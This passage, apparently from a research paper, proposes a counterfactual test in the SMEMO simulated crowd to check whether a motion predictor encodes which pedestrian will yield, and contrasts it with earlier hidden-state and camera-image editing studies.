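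None of these studies included this experiment. Taş and Wagner changed hidden states but did not match past motion or use control labels. Gagvani and colleagues matched past motion when they edited camera images, but their edits changed what the planner's own car should do. They did not test for another road user's intentions.

The simulated crowd that Marchetti and colleagues built for SMEMO would be an easy place to start. In that simulation, nobody stops during the observed 2 seconds, and slower walkers wait for faster ones. Researchers could therefore keep one walker's track the same and change only the other's speed, so that the first walker has to wait in one scene and can go first in the other. This would test whether a predictor encodes who will give way. Testing whether it encodes where a walker is heading would require a new simulation, because every walker in this one heads for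 the far side of the same circle.
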